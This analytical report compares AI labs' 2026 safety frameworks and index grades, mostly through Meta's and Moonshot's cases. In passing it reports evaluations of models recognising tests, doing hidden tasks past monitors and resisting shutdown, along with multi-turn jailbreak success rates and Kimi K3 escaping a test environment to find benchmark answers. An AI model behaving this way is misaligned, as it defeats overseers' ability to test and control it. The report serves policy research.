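Meta published the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026. Parts of it are stricter than the first. The main test for the two upper risk levels used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and is now whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. Meta also promises to publish a safety report with each major release, describe how it intends its models to behave, and assess the risks of using them internally.

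The framework also covers loss of control for the first time. Meta focuses on two controls, testing a model before release and monitoring it in use, rather than trying to list every way an AI system might cause a disaster. In many of those ways, the system would have to get past these controls. Meta therefore checks, for example, whether a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, or carry out a hidden task without the monitor detecting it. If a model does well on simple versions of these tasks, Meta tests it on harder, more realistic ones.

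Meta has weakened its promise to stop by changing its response to critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because Meta may continue only if it has validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. But Meta can now keep going if it judges its own safeguards good enough, whereas after stopping it would have needed a reason to start again. Permission to continue is also hard to reconcile with another part of the new text, where Meta calls the security that a critical-risk model needs "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

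Much of that judgement falls to Wang, who as chief AI officer oversees the evaluations and approves releases while also leading the division that builds the models. The index's reviewers objected that the board has no power over release decisions. This arrangement gives Wang's beliefs more influence over Meta's practice.

The reviewers also complained that Meta did not disclose its thresholds. That seems a little harsh, since Meta gives several illustrative numbers, but at least one is very lenient. On a test of whether models misbehave when acting as agents, for instance by resisting shutdown, Meta accepts a score of up to 50%. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta published the limit a day before it announced its safety evaluation results, so it may well have known Muse Spark's score when it chose the limit.

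### What Meta tested

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is about 150 pages long. Meta couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the risk "high". It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to spot users who kept making them. On one set of biology questions that could help someone develop a weapon, the model with these safeguards refused 98% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

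Some of the results were unflattering. An attacker that adapted its approach over several messages got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of cases, compared with 31.7% for Claude. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model it had examined, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Meta found signs that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, though none of these concerned dangerous abilities.

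Meta continued the testing with later models. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), it could no longer rule out high risk from cyberattacks either. The model's success rate on the Cybench hacking challenges had risen from 65.4% to 92.9% in about three months. Meta added safeguards for outside developers' use, and the score on the agent misbehaviour test fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Meta therefore did much better despite the lenient limit.

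Meta's safety testing did not improve in every respect after the Llama years. The index's evidence includes no trial with human volunteers for Muse Spark, although Meta had run such trials for Llama 3. It also lists no separate tests of whether the model could manipulate people, which is odd given that Meta owns Facebook and Instagram.

### The index before and after

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
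|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |
| Overall score | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, with a modest gain of 0.22 points. It was the only one of the eight companies graded in both editions whose score rose, so more generous grading is unlikely to explain the gain. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with more internal and outside testing, fuller threat modelling (working out how an attack or failure might unfold), and a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks. One reviewer still considered the framework inadequate on chemical and biological weapons.

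Meta's grade rose most in information sharing, the domain that counts survey replies and leaders' statements. Meta returned the survey this time, and the reviewers noticed a change of attitude after the reorganisation, so the increase is weak evidence of better testing. The risk assessment grade is better evidence, but it rose by only one step.

Other parts of the company changed less. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. Meta still hadn't signed the Code of Practice. Groups linked to Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and a trade association it belongs to opposed the Illinois bill in 2026.

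### Four readings of the change

Wang arrived before the improvements, so his beliefs could have caused them. His 2025 paper discussed loss of control, which Meta added to its framework only after he took over. But the first framework already covered the other two dangers he had named, biological weapons and hacking. LeCun's departure also fits the idea that leaders' beliefs affected Meta's safety practices, though there is little sign that he decided how much testing a release needed.

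The timing is limited evidence about whether leaders' beliefs affected Meta's practice. The index's December edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025, more than four months after Wang was hired, and still gave Meta a D. But labs mostly publish their tests when they release a model, and Muse Spark was Meta's first release in a year, so the grade isn't strong evidence against the belief explanation. Zuckerberg was in charge throughout and chose Wang, so he may have made the hire because his own views had changed, or because he wanted to catch up with the leading labs.

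Keeping the weights closed let Meta monitor for persistent misuse, but Meta could have done the extra testing for an open model too. The closed release may still have made it easier for Meta to be candid about risk. If Meta had rated an open model "high risk", it would have had to show that its safeguards could withstand retraining by users, or else hold back the release. It could give a closed model the same rating and still launch it.

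Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the company tested Muse Spark before and after adding protections because of the model's advanced reasoning. The model's greater ability may also have led Meta to keep the weights private, because the safeguards it chose for chemical and biological risks would be hard to preserve in an open release. But Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the weights private, since it began offering developers access to the model three months later.

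New legal duties are the fourth possibility. California's law took effect three months before the second framework, which uses the same computing threshold as the law. Meta also added a change log, protections for employees who report dangers, and a promise to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use, all of which resemble the law's requirements. The law explains these provisions well, but it doesn't explain why Meta published such detailed results, including embarrassing comparisons with competitors, when the law requires only summaries.

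Meta's case alone isn't enough to distinguish these readings, because the company's leaders, models, release policy and legal duties all changed within a year, and some of these changes probably caused others. The order of events doesn't help either, because the new framework, the more capable model and the closed release arrived almost together.

The framework still allows Meta to release a model openly later. For such a release, Meta promises to train the model further in dangerous subjects to find out how much it could help an attacker. If Meta did this and published the results in the same detail, closing the weights would no longer be a good explanation for its better testing. The effect of Wang's beliefs would be easier to judge if he left and a less worried successor had to decide whether to keep funding the tests.

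## Testing the explanations against each other

Meta changed in too many ways at once for its history to show which change mattered most. Comparing labs may help, because some are alike in most respects and differ in one.

### The nine graded labs

The table sets each lab's score in the July 2026 AI Safety Index beside three things that might explain it.

| Lab | Score | Leader's stance | Weights of graded flagship | Funding |
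|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Warns (Amodei) | Closed | Large |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Warns (Altman) | Closed | Large |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Warns (Hassabis) | Closed | Large |
| Meta | 1.32 | Silent or mixed (Zuckerberg) | Closed | Large |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Warns (Zhang) | Open | Smaller |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Silent or mixed | Closed | Large |
| xAI | 0.65 | Warns (Musk) | Closed | Large |
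| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Silent or mixed (Liang) | Open | Smaller |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Dismisses (Mensch) | Open | Smaller |

The scores and the information about weights come from the Future of Life Institute. The stance and funding entries are this report's own coding, and some are debatable. "Large" means the lab belongs to a very big company or has raised money on a similar scale. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is the hardest to classify.

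Altman's entry depends on the date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before his clearest warnings that year. At a summit in India earlier that year, he had suggested that people would probably need superintelligence to work out new ways of governing it, which is not a clear call for caution. "Silent or mixed" would be a defensible code for him at the time of the grading.

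Meta's entry is based on Zuckerberg's statements because he runs the company, although Alexandr Wang, who oversees its AI work, does warn about catastrophic risk. Alibaba Cloud's entry is the least certain because it is based only on the absence of a well-known warning from its leaders.

Alibaba is also hard to classify on openness. It releases the weights of many Qwen models, but the index graded Qwen 3.5 Max, whose weights Alibaba kept private. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba had done this with its top models since late 2025. The company then released the weights of a later flagship, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

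### Counting pairs

A pair count is a simple way to measure how well a label such as "warns" predicts the scores. It compares each lab whose leader warns with each lab whose leader doesn't, and counts how often the first scored higher. Five leaders warn and four don't, which makes 20 pairs. If the label had no predictive value, the lab whose leader warns would score higher in about half of them.

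Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each beat all four labs whose leaders don't warn about catastrophic risk, which gives 12 correct predictions. Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral but not Meta. xAI beat only DeepSeek and Mistral. In total, 17 of 20 predictions were correct, or 85%.

Closed weights predict the scores about equally well. Six labs kept their flagship's weights private and three released them. Pairing each closed lab with each open one gives 18 pairs, and the closed lab scored higher in 16. In the other two, Alibaba Cloud and xAI scored below Z.ai. The three labs with open flagships are also the three with less money, so funding also predicts 16 of the 18 pairs correctly, and no calculation on these nine labs can separate openness from funding.

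Neither result looks like pure luck. Of the 126 ways to pick five labs out of nine, only seven (5.6%) would give 17 or more correct predictions. Of the 84 ways to pick three, four (4.8%) would give 16 or more. But the difference between 85% and 89% is far too small to favour one explanation, and changing a single debatable entry can reverse it.

| Coding | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| **Leader warns** | 17 of 20 (85%) |
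| Altman as "silent or mixed" | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Meta judged by Wang instead of Zuckerberg | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Alibaba Cloud as "warns" | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| **Closed weights** | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Alibaba Cloud as open | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| **Large funding** | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| DeepSeek as large | 11 of 14 (79%) |

Most of the support for the belief explanation also comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without them, the worried leader's lab scores higher in only 5 of 8 pairs, which is little better than chance, while the better-funded lab still scores higher in 7 of 9. The three labs aren't really independent evidence either, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind built frameworks that resembled Anthropic's.

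### Why the explanations overlap

Most of the pairs are no help in choosing between belief and money as explanations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all have worried leaders and a lot of money, while DeepSeek and Mistral have neither. Both explanations therefore correctly predict the winner in all eight pairs between those groups.

The belief and money explanations predict different winners in only two pairs, Z.ai against Meta and Z.ai against Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai has the leader who worries about catastrophic risk, while the other two companies have more money and closed flagship models. Meta scored 0.44 points higher than Z.ai, which favours money or closed weights as the explanation. Z.ai scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which is effectively a tie, so only the Meta comparison helps to decide between the explanations.

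In 10 pairs of labs with similar funding, the lab with the worried leader scored higher in 8. In 8 pairs where both leaders had warned about catastrophic risk or neither had, the richer lab scored higher in 7. Belief and money could therefore each have a separate effect, though xAI and Z.ai appear in so many of these pairs that a change in either lab's score could change the results.

Several other labels fit the ranking even better. The five labs that returned the institute's survey are the five with the highest scores, so that label gets 20 out of 20. Replying helps a lab's grades, so willingness to answer questions may explain part of what looks like the effect of belief or money.

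Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body on AI safety, also gets 20 out of 20. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta belong to it and hold the top four places. Members have agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying abilities in their models. In February 2026 the forum said they had done so, but did not say which firms had shared what. Joining is itself partly a safety practice, so membership can't be treated as an independent cause. The perfect score mainly shows how easily a label can fit the ranking when there are only nine labs.

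### Leaving out what leaders say

The index gives labs some credit for their leaders' statements, which biases the test toward the belief explanation. All the indicators that explicitly credit such statements are in the information-sharing domain, so one remedy is to drop that domain and average the other five grades.

For example, Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment (0), a C- for current harms (1.7), a D- for safety frameworks (0.7), an F for existential safety (0) and a D- for governance (0.7). The average is 3.1 ÷ 5 = 0.62.

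| Lab | Average of five letter grades |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.80 |
| Meta | 1.00 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.62 |
| Z.ai | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.00 |

Alibaba Cloud passes Z.ai, and the rest of the order stays the same. That lowers the count for belief to 16 of 20 and raises the counts for closed weights and funding to 17 of 18. If Alibaba Cloud is classified as open, the count for closed weights is still 18 of 20.

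These averages are rough because the institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade. xAI's overall score of 0.65 became an F, although it was just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. An F can therefore mean a score well above zero, so the table's zero for Mistral is probably too low.

Working backwards from the overall scores is more accurate. Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 is the average of six domains, so its domain scores add up to about 5.28. Its D for information sharing is a score between 1.0 and 1.3, which leaves an average of 0.80 to 0.86 for the other five. The same calculation gives 0.78 to 0.84 for Alibaba Cloud. These ranges overlap, so nobody outside the institute can say which lab was ahead without information sharing. Every other lab keeps its place without it. Leaders' statements therefore seem to have had almost no effect on the July ranking, at least through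 the information-sharing domain.

They may have mattered more in the previous edition. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight labs, without Mistral, and those with worried leaders scored higher in all 15 pairs. Funding got only 9 of 12. But xAI and Z.ai were ahead of Meta by less than a tenth of a point, and they had much better grades for information sharing. Without that domain, Meta passes both of them and the count for belief falls to 13 of 15. (Averaging the letter grades gives 11 and a tie, which shows how coarse the letters are.)

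By July, Meta had passed xAI and Z.ai on the full score too, and xAI had fallen behind Alibaba Cloud. This test would have suggested in December that belief was the better predictor, but by July it would have shown no real difference.

The index also scores openness directly. In the current harms domain, one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which a lab can hardly do if it gives away the model's weights. Another gives credit for letting people run a model privately, which open weights make easy. The risk assessment domain covers only testing, so neither indicator affects a company's score there.

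In that domain, labs with worried leaders did better than the other labs in 15 of 20 pairs, tied in three and did worse in two, which compared xAI and Z.ai with Meta. Labs with large funding and closed flagships did better in 15 of 18 pairs and tied in the other three. This slightly favours resources or closed weights as the explanation, again because of Meta.

### xAI, Z.ai and Meta

xAI is a problem for every explanation. Its founder warns of extinction, it has a great deal of money, its flagship is closed, and it faces roughly the same laws as its American rivals. All of this predicts a high score, but it came seventh. It accounts for two of the three wrong predictions from belief and one of the two from funding.

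xAI belongs in the comparison because Musk's long record of warnings and his control of the company make it one of the best tests of the belief explanation. Without xAI, both explanations would look excellent, at 15 of 16 for belief and 14 of 15 for funding. With it included, the more reasonable conclusion is that safety practices also depend a lot on a founder's other priorities, such as catching up with OpenAI.

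Meta and Google DeepMind both belong to huge advertising companies, keep their flagship models closed and face American state laws. Hassabis warns about catastrophe and Zuckerberg mostly doesn't, and Google DeepMind scored 0.69 points higher than Meta, as the belief explanation predicts. But Meta and xAI are also both rich, closed and American, and xAI scored half as much as Meta even though Musk is the more worried founder.

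Google DeepMind's lead over Meta may come from its head start rather than from Hassabis's beliefs. It had a safety framework long before Meta did, and Meta's new AI division was only about a year old when the reviewers graded it. If Meta keeps improving and closes the gap while Zuckerberg's message stays the same, the head start would be the better explanation.

Participation in one voluntary disclosure scheme slightly supports the belief explanation. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a long questionnaire on their safety practices under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed substantive reports, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta, xAI and Mistral filed none. Meta could easily have afforded to file, so money doesn't explain its absence. But xAI didn't take part either, despite Musk's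 warnings.

Z.ai is most like DeepSeek and Mistral, which also release the weights of their flagship models and have less money than the largest labs. Z.ai scored 0.41 points above DeepSeek and 0.55 above Mistral, and its chief executive is the only one of the three who has warned about superintelligence. However, the institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to any safety leadership by the company. All three labs also got an F for risk assessment.

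### Other ratings

A result that appears in only one index may come from how its publisher designed the index. SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, rates the safety frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out its method and scores twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. A score of 0% on a criterion means that the framework doesn't mention it, and 100% means exemplary treatment (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

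In SaferAI's ratings of July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The three lowest scores are too close for their order to mean much. But Meta did about as well as Google DeepMind and xAI, whose leaders warn of catastrophe, even though Yann LeCun was still its chief scientist and its best models had open weights. Among labs that had written a framework, a leader's worry and closed weights did little to predict the framework's quality outside the top two.

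SaferAI's ratings aren't a fully independent check, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its safety frameworks domain. The ratings also don't cover Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework to rate.

METR compares the contents of twelve frameworks without grading them. Eight describe conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Meta's and Nvidia's do, but xAI's doesn't, although Musk had publicly asked every lab to pause. METR also lists the frameworks that say how often the company will run evaluations and those that say how it will bring out a model's hidden abilities. Both lists include Meta's framework but not xAI's.

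Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) takes a broader measure, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data and copyright to how people use them. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last at 14, behind DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Anthropic came second and OpenAI last, just below Meta. Leaders who warn about catastrophe therefore run some of the more transparent companies and some of the least transparent.

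The five companies with open weights outscored the eight with closed weights on average, both overall and in every domain of this index. This is the opposite of what we would expect if giving away weights made labs secretive about everything else. IBM, which scored 95 and isn't a rival to the leading labs, raised the open-weight average considerably, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were all in the bottom half. Open developers can therefore disclose a great deal, but the best-known ones mostly choose not to.

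The index also supports the idea that customers matter. The four companies that sell only to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, and earned around five times as many points on average for disclosing how they built their models. Business buyers may ask where the training data came from because it could cause them legal trouble. This fits Cohere's habit of documenting what its customers care about, but it doesn't show that such customers ask for tests of biological or cyberattack risks, which the index wasn't designed to measure.

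The two indexes graded different models, so comparisons between them need some care. Stanford CRFM (2025) assessed Meta on Llama 4 and xAI on Grok 3, both older than the models in the July 2026 safety index. Its staff also prepared the reports for Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney, which hadn't submitted any. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, more than any other company's, and some of the drop may reflect its decision to stop taking part.

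### Removing a dangerous skill before release

Comparing the nine graded labs can't establish whether open weights cause weak safety practices, because the labs with open-weight flagship models also have less money. Moonshot, a Chinese company outside the index, offers a more direct test. It announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't exceed what freely available models could already do.

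Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which let it measure their effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
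| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

This is more than Mistral, Z.ai or DeepSeek is known to have done for an open release. It combines a dangerous-capability evaluation, a safeguard and a published measurement of how well the safeguard worked. The safeguard also suits open weights, since users can't simply switch off a gap in a model's knowledge. Openness therefore doesn't prevent a lab from testing its models or making them less dangerous.

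The precaution was modest, though. Before the cuts, the model's success rate was 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's, and the cuts reduced that lead by less than 10 points. The released model is still more than twice as good at exploiting flaws as its predecessor. A lab determined not to spread hacking ability might have cut much more, or kept the weights private.

The cuts also did little harm that Moonshot's customers would notice. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Removing more material might have damaged ordinary programming skills, because finding a flaw to fix it is much like finding one to exploit it. The example shows that a lab will give up some dangerous ability when it loses little by doing so.

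Moonshot had several reasons to act that were unrelated to its founder's beliefs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, examined its previous model, Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) places the announcement amid wider alarm about AI-powered hacking.

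Outside pressure is therefore at least as good an explanation as the founders' beliefs. The institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and by October Moonshot had changed how it trained the model's successor in the area they had tested. This suggests that independent testing can affect labs that safety indexes don't grade, though the timing doesn't prove that the assessment caused the change.

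### Frameworks and legal deadlines

If legal duty drives safety practices, labs should publish or expand their frameworks as deadlines approach. The main dates are February 2025, when the frameworks promised at Seoul were due; August 2025, when the EU's duties on new models began; January 2026, when California's law took effect; and August 2026, when the EU could start enforcing its rules.

| Lab | First framework | Later changes |
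|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | New policy in February 2026, plus a separate compliance document |
| OpenAI | Within months of Anthropic's | Update in April 2025; separate document on Californian and EU rules in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Within months of Anthropic's | Wider coverage, including manipulation and internal use |
| Meta | February 2025 | Second version in April 2026 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 |
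| Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | None |

The Future of Life Institute found that the five labs with frameworks published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. But all five had published at least a draft by February 2025, before California passed its law and before the EU's duties began, so legal duty can't explain why they wrote frameworks in the first place. Belief is a plausible explanation for Anthropic, which moved first and without any deadline. The Seoul promise is a better explanation for Meta and xAI, which both published within days of its deadline.

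Breaking that promise carried no penalty, and Mistral and Z.ai missed the deadline. Companies seem to keep a voluntary pledge only when they already have some reason to, such as Cohere's wish to reassure buyers.

Law explains the later additions better. Anthropic's compliance document describes how staff will detect serious incidents and report them to the authorities, as the Californian and European rules require. The second version of Meta's framework and the last two versions of xAI's also contain provisions that closely match their legal duties. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic also loosened its promise to pause, Meta replaced its promise to stop, and xAI removed its numerical limits. California requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, so a lab can lengthen its framework, weaken its commitments, and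 still comply.

Legal duties don't always appear in a company's own policies, either. In the institute's survey, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law already required it to report the worst ones.

The law's effect on Mistral is harder to see, because the EU lets companies send most of their safety documents to regulators privately. If Mistral has written a framework for the AI Office, the law has changed the company's practice without making the company more transparent. That change would not appear in the index or in any comparison that relies on public documents.

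China's labelling rule offers a cleaner test. It covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and the authorities have acted against companies that didn't comply. The institute credits DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with marking AI-generated text, based on the rule rather than on checks of each product. It found no such marking at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. On this practice, DeepSeek, whose founder hardly speaks in public, is ahead of Anthropic, which has the best safety grade.

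Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk is only advisory. A national governance framework recommends regular tests for loss of control and special attention to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A draft standard in Shanghai lists dangerous abilities that evaluators should look for, including deception and self-replication. If the government made such tests compulsory and the three Chinese labs then began to report them, that would be strong evidence for the legal-duty explanation, because Zhang's and Liang's beliefs would presumably not have changed.
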